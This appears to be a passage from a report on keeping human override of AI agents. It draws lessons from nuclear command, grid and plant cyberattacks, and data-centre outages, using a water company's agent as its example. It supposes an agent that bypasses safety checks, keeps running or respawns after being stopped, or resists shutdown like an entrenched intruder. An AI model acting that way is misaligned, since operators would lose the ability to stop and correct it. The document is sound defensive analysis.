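Hayes still finds serious gaps. STRATCOM calculates how likely a weapon is to reach its target without including the crew figure, the probability that the crew receives and acts on the order. In his hypothetical example, a missile that works 90% of the time, with a crew figure of 85%, succeeds only 76.5% of the time. Each service may calculate the crew figure in its own way, and nothing in the instruction explains how a drop in link quality should change it.

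His deeper objection comes from Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense. Carter argued in 1987 that nobody can give a meaningful single probability of staying connected in a nuclear war, because the probability changes by the minute. Aircraft fly out of range, batteries run down, generators run out of fuel, and some links come back. A commander can infer very little about the second hour of an attack from a peacetime connectivity of 99%. The measure also covers only orders to act. Hayes reports no similar measure of the probability that a crew would receive and obey an order to stop.

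### AI inside nuclear command

Older forms of AI have been part of the warning system for years. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes rule-based programs that use sensor data to identify a missile launch and its path, then pass the result to human operators to check. A newer NORAD tool combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Planners have preferred programs whose reasoning people can follow and that always give the same output for the same input, which rules out most of today's large models.

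John Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its nuclear command systems. That seems to conflict with the programs already in use, unless he means modern machine learning. He still expects AI to enter these systems through neighbouring intelligence and conventional military systems.

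Arguments that AI would help a nuclear command system survive an attack mostly concern communications and maintenance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports on a workshop of 30 specialists, who thought AI could help verify who had sent a signal and might eventually keep operations going where communications have failed. They saw little risk in using it to predict which parts need maintenance. Mishra and Reiner add that continuous software monitoring of a network can detect anomalies and alert staff sooner. Faster analysis might also give a president more time to decide.

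Shanahan objects that AI would distort what leaders see. An error in one model can spread to others that rely on its output, and people under extreme stress tend to trust a machine's answer. An AI-written assessment could also pass through several layers of staff and reach a president without anyone mentioning its origin. Enemies could add faked recordings of leaders or tamper with the data. Cortino and Murphy likewise warn that an adversary could use AI to disrupt orders or sensor readings. Some workshop participants doubted even that AI would give leaders extra time, since faster analysis may push everyone to decide faster.

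These arguments are mostly about different equipment, so they can both be right. People can check whether a program has found a working radio route, because the message either arrives with a valid code or doesn't, but if a program judges whether an attack is under way, nobody can check its answer before the deadline. Workshop participants made a similar distinction and were least worried about output that people can validate without time pressure. Tools that merge sensor data are a difficult case. They may catch attacks that separate systems would miss, but if radar and satellite data both pass through one program before anyone sees them, that program becomes a shared point of failure, like the switch in Colorado.

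Under stated US policy, a human will remain "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. A 2024 defence law added a policy statement that AI should not compromise the checking of orders or the requirement for positive human action to carry them out. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed on the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

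None of this is a binding international rule, and the workshop found no agreement on what human control means in practice. It also identified no US guidance for judging proposals to add AI. A human who approves a launch based on false information still satisfies the wording of most such statements. The US policy is stronger than most because it also covers the actions that inform the decision.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

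A missile in its silo does nothing until it receives a launch order, so losing contact with it is usually safe. In 2010, 50 missiles were out of contact for most of an hour and stayed in their silos. AI agents cut off for that long would have kept placing orders and changing settings. The nuclear record is therefore poor evidence that a cut-off AI system would be safe, even though most people find it reassuring that decades of faults and lost links have never led to a launch.

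Ending a nuclear war already under way is a closer match for stopping an AI agent, but the historical record on it is limited. According to an Air Force history published by the US Department of Defense, surviving leaders in a war in the early missile age would probably have lost contact with their forces and might not have learned the outcome for hours or days. Planners did not know how the country could receive and grant a cease-fire request during the exchange. The US government officially counts ending nuclear operations among the purposes of NC3, but most of the published engineering supports the order to begin them.

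Positive control is the arrangement most worth copying. Strategic Air Command (SAC) bombers already in flight turned back unless they received a new order to attack. An AI agent could work the same way if it needed a new approval before each large purchase or each change to a safety setting. But the bombers had a safe state to return to, because they had enough fuel to get back and a runway to land on. A chemical plant in mid-reaction has no equivalent, so a designer has to build one before the plant's AI system can safely back out whenever no order arrives.

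The always/never problem also applies to stop orders, which should always work when the right person gives them and never when an intruder does. A mistaken launch cannot be undone, but a mistaken stop usually only interrupts service for some hours. An operator can therefore delegate the power to stop, for instance to the night engineer and the data centre technician, far more freely than a president could delegate the power to launch, and can accept weaker authentication. But the operator has to be almost as strict as a missile crew if a stop would cut off a town's water.

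Despite its dangers, Perimeter offers a usable idea because it did not treat a loss of contact as sufficient evidence of an attack. An AI agent that loses contact could likewise switch to a degraded mode at once and shut down completely only if something else, such as a local sensor, also indicated trouble. That would make it harder for an enemy to shut off the water just by cutting a cable.

Maintaining human override of AI systems is harder than maintaining command of nuclear weapons, for two reasons. Nuclear forces have dedicated links, trained crews and regular tests, yet the Air Force still let a known fault recur after twelve years, and a commercial operator will probably do worse. Missiles also have no tasks that a shutdown would interrupt, so nuclear history contains no case of equipment working against its own controls.

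### What secrecy hides

The public record consists largely of what governments chose to release and what leaked. The Air Force kept the 1961 alarm secret for four months, partly because it feared people would think an error had brought the country to the brink of war. According to the National Security Archive, the Air Force made the film *SAC Command Post* in 1963 and 1964 to show that nobody could start a nuclear war without authority, in response to worries about its image after *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail-Safe*. Official descriptions of nuclear safeguards from that period were partly advertising, so they deserve some skepticism.

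The numbers that would matter most to a designer of AI overrides are also secret. The instruction Hayes obtained defines the reliability of crews and procedures, but the censored text omits the measured values, the number of tests and the confidence in the results. Outsiders don't know who holds advance authority today or what the British letters contain, and they know of only a few Soviet and Russian accidents. A country with a long list of known failures may be careless, or it may just publish more.

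Even insiders have trouble judging the nuclear command system. General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, told Congress in 2019 that he had not once lost contact with the nuclear force in 27 months. He added that he couldn't really explain why the system worked so well, because earlier generations had built it 50 years before along many different paths.

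## Incident reports of attacks on industrial control systems

Power companies and chemical plants resemble the water company more than missile silos do, because their equipment runs continuously and a shutdown interrupts something people need. Intruders have attacked several, and investigators have published accounts of what the operators lost and how they recovered it.

### How people supervise a plant

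In a typical plant, sensors measure quantities such as pressure, temperature and water level. Controllers, small rugged computers near the machinery, read the sensors and adjust valves, pumps and switches. Operators in a control room use the same screens to watch the readings and send commands to the controllers. On an electricity grid, the control room may be many kilometres from the equipment. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes the substations that connect wind and solar farms to the Polish grid as typically unmanned. A unit on site passes readings and commands between the substation and the grid company over a main link and a backup.

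Hazardous plants add a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors and controllers that brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. E&E News, a US energy news service, compares one such system to a household circuit breaker. The system stops the process if enough of its devices detect a problem. This kind of protection works without an operator or a command channel, and it should share as little equipment as possible with the ordinary controls.

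Engineers commonly make these systems fail-safe. For example, an electric current may hold a shut-off valve open against a spring. If someone cuts the cable or the power fails, the spring closes the valve and the plant trips (shuts down automatically).

A trip can be dangerous even when the plant reaches its safe state. Suddenly closing a valve on a long pipe full of moving liquid sends a pressure wave back along the pipe that can burst it. Some materials solidify as they cool. Staff then have to restart the plant, taking it through temperatures and pressures that they seldom see in normal operation. The 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 people, happened while staff were restarting a unit.

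In electricity grids, by contrast, a circuit breaker on a power line generally stays in its last position when it loses the signal from the control room, because disconnecting lines whenever a data link failed would cause blackouts.

### Ukraine, December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), written for E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, reports that the intruders took over the operators' workstations, locked the operators out and opened the breakers through the companies' own control software. They then wiped computers, so the operators could no longer see the state of the grid. Thousands of bogus calls also blocked one company's call centre, so its customers couldn't report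 outages.

The intruders had also disabled the devices that carried orders to the substations, so getting the workstations back would not have been enough to restore command. They had arranged for the power supply to at least one company's own buildings or computer rooms to fail as well.

The three Ukrainian power companies attacked in 2015 regained control by switching to manual operation. According to *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, from the NATO-affiliated research centre CCDCOE, people had to work on site at the substations to return them to normal. One company had 30 substations disconnected for three hours, and the outages across all three companies lasted several hours. When the US government published its account two months after the attack, all three were still running with constraints.

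*Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), relies on interviews with staff at six organisations. The US team could not independently review the technical evidence. E-ISAC's investigators had malware samples and some logs, but no recording of network traffic during the attack. They were sceptical at first because industrial companies often blame malware for ordinary faults, but the evidence changed their minds.

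CISA advised companies to practice operating or shutting down safely while assuming that the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". The agency had human intruders in mind, but the advice also applies to a plant whose AI agent is misbehaving.

### Ukraine, December 2016

At 23:53 on 17 December 2016, a Kyiv-area substation belonging to Ukrenergo, Ukraine's national transmission company, lost power. The public record contains little about what the substation's operators could see. Slowik (2018), an industrial security researcher, listed critical questions that earlier accounts left open, including how the intruders entered the control network.

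In 2015 people had opened the breakers by remote control, but in 2016 malware opened them. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) describes it as the first malware to deliver such an effect on a grid "semi-autonomously". With a program issuing commands to their equipment, operators switched to manual operation, and Slowik reports that they began restoring power within 30 minutes. The outage lasted about an hour, according to OT Security Notes (2026), lecture notes on industrial security.

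The intruders also tried and failed to disable protective relays, the devices that detect faults on a line and disconnect it before equipment burns out. Dragos, a security firm, argues that the short outage was probably meant to prepare for this attack on the grid's protection. Manual fallback is quick partly because staff can trust such devices to catch their mistakes. If the attempt had worked, crews hurrying to reconnect the power by hand would have lacked some of that protection.

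### Saudi Arabia, 2017

The Triton malware attacked a safety instrumented system at a plant that E&E News identifies as Petro Rabigh, a large refinery and chemical complex on the Red Sea. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), from the US research organisation MITRE, reported that nobody had confidently identified the victim.

The operators saw few signs of the attack. In June 2017, a safety controller shut down part of the plant for no apparent reason. Its manufacturer, Schneider Electric, tested it in a laboratory and found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. On the evening of 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of the plant again, but engineers in the control room noticed nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor.

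In the TRITON attack, the operators lost the assurance that the plant would shut itself down in an emergency, though published accounts don't describe them losing their ordinary controls. Investigators found at least six compromised safety controllers. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the malware's design gave the intruders complete remote control of the safety system. Julian Gutmanis, who led the investigation according to E&E News's sources, described the worst case as explosions and a release of toxic gas.

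The plant reached a safe state without any human decision, but this seems to have been partly luck. The FBI traces the shutdown to bugs in the malware, which several controllers detected as an anomaly. Jeffries and colleagues attribute it more to the controllers' internal checks. Both explanations may be right, since the checks worked by detecting faults that the bugs caused. Better-written malware might have stayed hidden until the plant needed its safety system.

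The plant was down for more than a week, and getting the intruders out took longer. A team from Saudi Aramco, a part-owner, could not remove them, so the company hired the security firm FireEye. When staff changed passwords and added a second login step, the intruders got round both. According to WaterISAC, the US water industry's information-sharing centre, Gutmanis recalled that the plant restarted after the second shutdown while the responders still could not rely on its safety systems.

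### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during a cold spell, intruders attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a large plant supplying heat to nearly half a million customers, and a smaller heat plant.

At the wind and solar farms, the grid companies could no longer monitor or control the substations, but electricity generation continued. In two cases the intruders also disabled protective relays. They had corrupted or erased the software in many of the on-site units, so regaining control probably meant sending people to each unmanned substation. CERT Polska reports no effect on the stability of the grid, and analyses found that it would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. A senior minister gave a much more alarming account at the time, saying the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, as quoted in The Record's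 *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*.

The intruders tried to destroy the data on the large heat plant's computers. Security software stopped the destruction already under way on more than 100 machines and blocked a second attempt the same day.

The smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, came closer to serious trouble. At about 7 a.m. its steam turbine and a water treatment system stopped. Staff saw the stoppage, but the company assumed that a contractor doing maintenance at the site had made a mistake. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the intruders had halted several controllers and set passwords that kept staff from restarting or reprogramming them.

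Staff began resetting the controllers to factory settings and reloading the control programs from backups at about 7:30 a.m., while the intruders were still active in the network. The intruders remained active until about 10:10. CERT Polska describes the outage as short but does not give its length. Customers did not lose heat or electricity. The repair erased the controllers' logs, and the investigation took more than three months.

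### Losing control and losing it to someone else

The Polish wind farms kept working after they lost all remote control, as German wind turbines did in 2022 when an attack on a satellite network cut off their remote monitoring. In Ukraine in 2015, however, the command channel still worked, and an intruder used it to black out whole districts. Losing contact with equipment may therefore do less harm than letting an intruder control it. This supports designing command channels that staff can cut quickly, even if they then lose remote control themselves.

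Like the missiles that lost contact in 2010, the wind farms are poor evidence of how an AI agent would behave when cut off from its operators. A wind turbine's controller does a narrow job within fixed limits, and engineers know what it will do if left alone for a day, but nobody can be as sure what the water company's agent would do.

Triton shows that a disabled safety system, unlike a loss of contact, has no symptoms until an emergency, because the plant runs equally well without it on an ordinary day. If someone tampered with the gateway meant to cut off the water company's agent, the engineer would likewise discover the fault only on the night of the attack, unless somebody had been testing the cut-off regularly.

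In two of these cases, people mistook a real attack for a fault, an error that did not come up in the nuclear alarms. In Saudi Arabia the mistake gave the intruders roughly two more months. In Poland it did little harm that day, since reloading the controllers was the right repair whether a contractor or an intruder had stopped them. An operator who isn't sure why an AI agent is misbehaving could first look for a response that suits several possible causes. Disconnecting the agent from the pumps and restoring the last approved schedule would help against a bad model, a stolen password or a faulty update, but it would not remove an intruder, so someone still has to find the cause.

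### What manual fallback depends on

Manual fallback worked best on the Ukrainian grid. A breaker is either open or closed, and a trained person standing next to it can usually tell which and change it. The smaller Polish plant recovered without running its turbine by hand, because staff could reach the controllers and had usable backups. Neither approach would have been enough at the Saudi plant. People can't watch thousands of pressures and temperatures in a refinery and react as fast as a safety system, so the plant needed outside specialists.

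The speed of a manual recovery depends on how many crews a company can send out. Suppose a company has to visit 30 substations and each visit takes 40 minutes, including the drive. Ten crews would finish in two hours, but two crews would take ten hours. Shelling, blocked roads or an evacuation would make both times longer. The 2015 and 2016 attacks came during a war, but neither report describes crews working under fire at the substations.

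Companies that can operate substations remotely seldom need to visit them, which can tempt them to employ fewer crews. E-ISAC judged that automation had also made the three Ukrainian companies attractive targets, because an attacker could open breakers at many substations remotely. The companies recovered by using older working methods that they had kept. *OT Security Notes* concludes that manual operation was critical to the recovery and that full automation could prolong an outage.

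Operators can lose their skills even if they stay in their jobs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators who rarely control a process by hand get worse at it, yet have to take over when conditions are abnormal and the task is hardest. Staff in the Ukrainian and Polish cases still knew their equipment, so those cases don't test her argument. They show that manual fallback can work, but not how long a company can go without practising it.

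An AI agent could make manual takeover harder if it saves money by running the pumps in patterns that staff can't reproduce. The water company should plan its manual fallback around a simpler schedule that the available crew can manage, even if the town gets lower water pressure, and keep that schedule on paper or on a computer that the agent can't change.

### Controls that software cannot change

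One response to Triton is to keep some protections that contain no software. Jeffries and colleagues recommend physical barriers such as pressure relief valves, which open automatically when pressure gets too high, and walls that contain spilled chemicals. They also point out that safety systems can use relay-based logic, in which wired electrical switches trigger a shutdown. An intruder can't reprogram these relays over a network. If the safety system is out of order, they advise having staff watch the process and trigger the emergency shutdown by hand if necessary.

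The Saudi plant already had one such control, a physical key switch on each safety controller. The intruders could overwrite only the controllers whose key someone had left in "program" mode. A mechanical safeguard can therefore fail through neglect, but an inspector can check its position by sight. The FBI recommends checking the keys regularly and showing an alarm on operators' screens whenever a controller is in program mode.

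The objection to relays and hard-wired switches is their cost. They need installation, inspection and testing, and engineers must physically rewire them when the process changes. They also provide less information about their own faults than a digital controller can. Each extra device that can shut down a plant can also do so by mistake. E&E News puts Petro Rabigh's annual sales at more than $9 billion, or roughly $170 million a week, so a false shutdown of even part of such a plant is expensive.

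That objection is strong against duplicating every digital control, but much weaker against duplicating the few that prevent the worst outcomes. Jeffries and colleagues suggest examining each layer of protection whose failure could seriously harm people or the environment. Independent layers also save money in a crisis, since a plant with enough of them may be able to keep operating while engineers repair its safety system.

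For the water company, a float switch could stop a pump when a tank is full, and a mechanical limit on the dosing equipment could cap how much chemical enters the water. A hand-operated switch at the works could disconnect the agent from the pumps. These would work regardless of what the agent's model produced or who held its passwords. None of them would stop the agent from ordering ten lorryloads of chemicals, because ordering takes place in software at other companies.

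### Which attacks become known

Nobody can estimate from these cases how often an override fails under attack, because blackouts and plant shutdowns are investigated, while an attack that staff stop in ten minutes may never become public. The attack on the large Polish heat plant is a rare published case of a blocked attack, and it happened on the same day as others that succeeded.

Some failures also go unrecorded. The smaller Polish plant reported its stoppage for information only, and CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day. It now urges companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks, which The Record notes is more than the European Union's cybersecurity law requires. Investigators could reconstruct the attack only because one router had kept its event log through a factory reset. Other plants may have recorded similar events as contractor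 errors.

None of the published accounts describes a powerful AI running any of these sites. The closest parallel to an AI that resists being stopped is a human intruder who stays in the system and reacts to the defenders. The only detailed example is from Saudi Arabia, where the defenders struggled. In Poland the intruders were still active more than two and a half hours after recovery began, and they seem to have left when they had finished. The quick recoveries in Ukraine and Poland are therefore encouraging evidence that staff can repair damage, but weak evidence that they could regain control from an adversary trying to keep it. Exercises in which crews rebuild a grid against a live opposing team test this more directly.

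### Official guidance on AI and on isolation

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. The guidance lists possible benefits of AI, such as efficiency and lower costs, and risks that include "OT process models drifting over time or safety-process bypasses". A model drifts when it gradually stops matching the real plant, for example as pumps wear out. Operators then need to notice that the AI is wrong and be able to overrule it. In a safety-process bypass, the AI gets around a check that was supposed to constrain it.

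Triton is a good reason to take the warning about bypasses literally. If an AI agent can change the settings of a safety instrumented system, then a fault in the agent, or an attacker who steals its credentials, can disable the last automatic protection. Jeffries and colleagues recommend separating the safety system's network from the ordinary controls, and an AI agent should be on the network for the ordinary controls. It could still read the safety system's measurements through a one-way link out of that system, which the FBI recommends for any application that needs them.

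E-ISAC's 2016 advice comes closer to a procedure for override. It proposes that companies prepare to pause control signals from any equipment they no longer trust, cut off whole sections of the network if necessary and allow only manual operation. Companies could treat an AI agent as equipment of this kind and cut it off without first having to prove whether the agent or an intruder was responsible.

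Governments have since begun asking companies to prepare for this on a larger scale. In May 2026 CISA launched the CI Fortify initiative. The law firm Crowell & Moring's note *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) describes the scenario as a geopolitical conflict in which an enemy attacks control networks while communications are degraded. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said operators must be able to isolate vital systems and "continue operating in that isolated state", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

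More detailed international guidance followed in July. New Zealand's edition, NCSC-NZ's *Advice for isolating vital systems* (2026), explains that the guidance is needed because state-sponsored intruders position themselves in infrastructure in advance so that they can disrupt it in a crisis. According to WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026), the guidance asks operators to identify their vital systems and most critical customers, sort their networks by importance and trust, and prepare to run in isolation for an extended period. ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian agency that led the work, intends isolation for periods of increased threat as well as for actual incidents.

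The water company's agent runs on distant servers, so disconnecting the works from outside networks would immediately end its control of the pumps, even if the agent and the data centre's staff did not cooperate. The agent could still place chemical orders from outside, and the works would have to manage without it until it was reconnected. If the company instead ran the agent on a computer at the works, the agent would stay connected to the pumps during the isolation, but engineers elsewhere and the model's developer could not reach it. The company would then need someone inside the works on every shift with the authority and means to switch it off.

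## Incident reports of struck data centres and failed networks

Even after isolating the waterworks, the company would need a way to stop the agent's program in its distant data centre. The March 2026 drone strikes on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, provide the best public evidence on whether customers can control rented servers during an enemy attack on the buildings.

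### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power and network connections. Customers who want their software to survive a fire or a power cut run copies of it in several zones of the same region.

On the afternoon of 1 March, local time, objects struck an AWS data centre in one of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire, 404 Media reported. The next morning a site in Bahrain lost power, which AWS at first called a "localized power issue". According to The Stack, AWS confirmed drone strikes nearly 36 hours after it first reported disruption. Drones had hit two facilities in the UAE directly, and a nearby strike had damaged the Bahrain site. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*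 that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of the updates AWS posted, reports that two of the three UAE zones were badly impaired. The third kept working, but some of its services suffered because they depended on the other two. Customers in both regions had trouble with rented servers, file storage and databases. They also had trouble with server monitoring, and with the web console and command-line program they use to start and stop servers.

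Failures in the interface for controlling servers matter most to someone trying to stop a program. In Bahrain on 2 March, this interface returned errors to some customers while servers in the undamaged zones kept running. AWS advised them to keep retrying and had restored the interface for those zones by early evening. Until then, an engineer might have had to send a stop command to a working server several times.

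AWS worked to restore the console by routing traffic around the damaged buildings. By 3 March the console was working again, although most of the underlying services in the UAE were still offline, according to *AWS Outage* (2026), a status page from Red Hat, a software company whose customers ran programs there. A console can recover before the services it controls because it needs only a working network and some computers in any location, while a customer's data may be on disks in a flooded room.

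Repairs took far longer than AWS first expected. On 2 March it predicted that the damaged Bahrain zone would need "many hours", then, a few hours later, at least a day. Bahrain had a second disruption later that month amid more drone activity, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026). On 30 April AWS said that neither region could yet support customers' applications, and Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that full recovery could take nearly half a year.

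On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore anything customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones or only in Bahrain. AWS was by then also trying to recover the UAE zone that had worked normally in March, according to StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*, which reproduces part of the announcement. Most customers had re-established operations in other regions.

AWS named no AI service in its main update of 3 March. AI agents may still have been running in the damaged zones, because AWS would count an agent's program on a rented server only as a server. The updates also contain nothing about whether any customer tried and failed to stop a program. Later on 3 March AWS began sending its Bahrain updates directly to the affected customers, so the fullest record is probably private.

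### Why separate zones failed together

TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that availability zones exist to cover for one another after a localised failure such as a fire. They have to be fairly close together, because a program that keeps identical data in two places must wait for each change to travel between them. AWS puts the zones of a region within 100 kilometres of one another. They are far enough apart to escape the same flood or building fire, but a single war can still damage several of them. In the beta-factor model, a war raises the fraction of failures that the zones share.

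Amazon also owned all of the zones. If the Revolutionary Guard's stated motive was the real one, it chose its targets partly for that reason. A customer with one copy of its software in the UAE and another in Bahrain still relied on a single company that Iran wanted to hurt. According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), AWS said that the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and exceeded what its multi-zone services are designed to withstand.

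Customers are responsible for keeping their own copies outside the region, and in March AWS urged them to move their workloads to the United States, Europe or Asia. The water company should also keep copies of whatever it needs to override the agent, including a list of the agent's credentials, contact details for the people who can halt it and the log of its actions. If the only log had been in the lost UAE zone, the company would have had to ask every supplier what the agent had ordered.

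### Operators locked out of their own machines

AWS's customers depended on another company for their controls. Facebook and the Canadian telecoms company Rogers owned their networks but still lost the means of managing them.

On 4 October 2021, a command sent during routine maintenance cut the connections between Facebook's data centres and the internet. A bug in the checking program that should have blocked the command let it through, according to Facebook's *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage* (2021).

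An automatic safeguard then made the failure worse. Facebook's smaller sites answer the queries that turn a web name into a server's address. Each site withdraws from the internet if it can't reach the data centres, because this usually means its own connection is faulty. When every connection went down, all the sites withdrew at once. They were still working, but nobody could reach them, and engineers lost many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. A rule that AI agents stop when they lose contact could fail in the same way. The rule is sensible for a single agent with a broken link, but a company with 500 agents could lose all of them to one network fault.

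Facebook's out-of-band channel also failed, and the company's account of the outage doesn't include the reason. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where security measures against intruders delayed them by making the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to modify even with physical access. The outage lasted about six hours, according to APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook's Mistakes*.

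Facebook considers better everyday security worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That is reasonable for equipment that an intruder could reprogram. For an emergency stop, an operator could keep strict checks on changing or restarting a server but make it much easier for staff on site to switch it off, although this would also make sabotage easier.

When Rogers' core network failed on 8 July 2022, staff also lost the management network they needed to repair it, because the management network ran over the core. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), written for Canada's telecoms regulator, reports that staff deleted a filter while tidying up router settings. The resulting flood of data crashed the core routers within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, including emergency calls, and full recovery took 26 hours.

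The Rogers staff who had to fix the network also relied on it for their own phones and internet. They took just over two hours to reach the operations centre, and the company took nearly five hours to send SIM cards from rival networks to its remote sites. Staff had no error logs from the crashed routers, and the company had made several changes that night, any of which might have been to blame. Although the failure was obvious almost immediately, they misdiagnosed it at first and took about 14 hours to find the cause.

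Rogers had not turned on a feature that returns a router to its previous settings if the engineer making a change loses contact before confirming it. Xona Partners found it unclear whether the feature would have helped with the routers where the error occurred. The feature works like an expiring permission, and a similar one would suit an AI agent that schedules pumps. If nobody at the works confirmed a new schedule within an hour, the pumps could return to the last approved one.

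Both outages were accidents, so they are evidence of hidden dependencies but do not show how often an attacker would find one, or how an intruder would respond to the repairs. A management link that fails along with the main network after a typing error will also fail with it after a missile strike. Recovery would probably take longer in a war, because in these outages the buildings were intact, the roads were safe and Rogers could use its rivals' networks. The faults also stayed the same while engineers looked for them, and forged data could have misled the engineers more than missing data did.

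### An attack through the management network

Rogers has since built a physically separate management network and given its incident teams phones on other companies' networks. Xona Partners also recommends that telecoms companies consider satellite links as a backup for remote sites. These links bypass damaged cables on the ground, but an attacker can disable them too.

On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, an intruder disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network in Europe owned by the US company Viasat. According to Viasat's report, the intruder entered through a misconfigured remote-access device, reached the part of the network used to manage the rest, and sent legitimate management commands that overwrote data the modems needed to connect. The satellite was unharmed, and a factory reset could repair a modem, but Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000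 replacements by the time it published the report.

Rogers had made its management network too hard to reach in an emergency. On KA-SAT, an intruder was able to reach the management network and use it against customers. A second route to an AI agent provides a backup, but anyone who takes over that route can give the agent orders. The operator therefore has to guard it at least as well as the main route and check it for intruders, even though staff rarely use it.

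The Viasat attack also cut off remote supervision of 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe made by the German company Enercon, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept generating in automatic mode, according to a company statement published by evwind.es, but if one developed a fault, a service team had to visit it to reset it. Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines* reported that 618 wind farms were still cut off on 22 March. Enercon had reconnected more than 95% of the turbines by 19 April, according to Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack* (2022).

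Grid operators kept their own access to the turbines and could still reduce output if grid stability required it. The most urgent kind of override therefore remained available, although the attack disabled routine supervision for weeks.

The water company could copy this arrangement by adding a second route to the data centre that accepts only a command to stop the agent. An intruder who took over this route could interrupt the service but couldn't give the agent new instructions or restart it. The company would still need a manual fallback for the pumps.

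### Cutting the power

If no command gets through, cutting the electricity may still stop a data centre as a last resort. It did so in the UAE, where firefighters shut off both the mains supply and the generators at a burning data centre. Cutting only the mains supply from outside is much less likely to work.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a part failed on a high-voltage power line in the eastern United States. Automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect the line, which caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. Data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts responded by switching to their own backup supply. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes the event and reports that utility equipment did not disconnect any of the data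 centres. The review does not name the state, but Data Center Dynamics places the data centres in Virginia and counts 60 of them.

Backup systems take over in stages. Batteries or a spinning flywheel power the computers immediately, for long enough to start a diesel generator. Some data centres count disturbances, and typically switch to backup if they detect three within a minute. They then stay on backup until staff switch them back by hand. Most of the data centres in the 2024 event did this, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand stayed off the grid for hours.

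A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when a wire pulled loose in northern Virginia. About 3,800 megawatts of data centre demand moved to backup power, the most that PJM, the regional grid operator, had ever experienced. Grid voltage rose when the first group of data centres disconnected, and the high voltage caused a second group to switch to backup. They returned within 30 minutes, according to preliminary findings presented alongside Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*.

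These systems worked as intended. If a utility cut power to the data centre that runs the water company's agent, generators with three days of fuel on site would probably keep the agent running for three days, or longer if lorries could still deliver more. Cutting power reliably means disconnecting the batteries and generators too, which usually requires someone inside the building who knows the equipment and has permission to use the switches. There may be nobody in the building during an air raid.

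Shutting off many data centres at once would also disturb the grid. In July 2026 the sudden drop in demand raised voltage and frequency, and PJM took about nine minutes to bring the imbalance between supply and demand back within its limit. Operators planning an emergency stop on that scale would have to coordinate it with the grid company. Proposals to shut down AI by attacking its infrastructure face the same problem. When Facebook restored its services, it did so gradually because a sudden rise in demand could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Operators also have to make sure that the agent doesn't start again when power returns, because many programs restart automatically with their server.

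### Services designed to stay up

Backup generators, spare zones and copies in other regions let most of AWS's Gulf customers resume work after the strikes. The same features can keep an unwanted program running. Companies often use software that checks whether a program is responding and starts a new copy elsewhere if it isn't. That software may be unable to distinguish a program that an engineer stopped from one lost in a drone strike. The water company's engineer might shut down the agent's server in the Gulf at 2 a.m. and find ten minutes later that a copy in Europe is buying chemicals.

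A cut link could be worse, because the original may still be running when the copy starts. Both would then place orders and change pump schedules, unless the copy waited until the original's time-limited permission expired.

An operator whose credentials still work can stop software that has moved to another region, because the move doesn't change who owns the account. The new region may well have a more reliable command channel than the old one. Customers who left the Gulf in March moved from a region where controls were failing to regions where they worked, so relocation probably made override easier for them.

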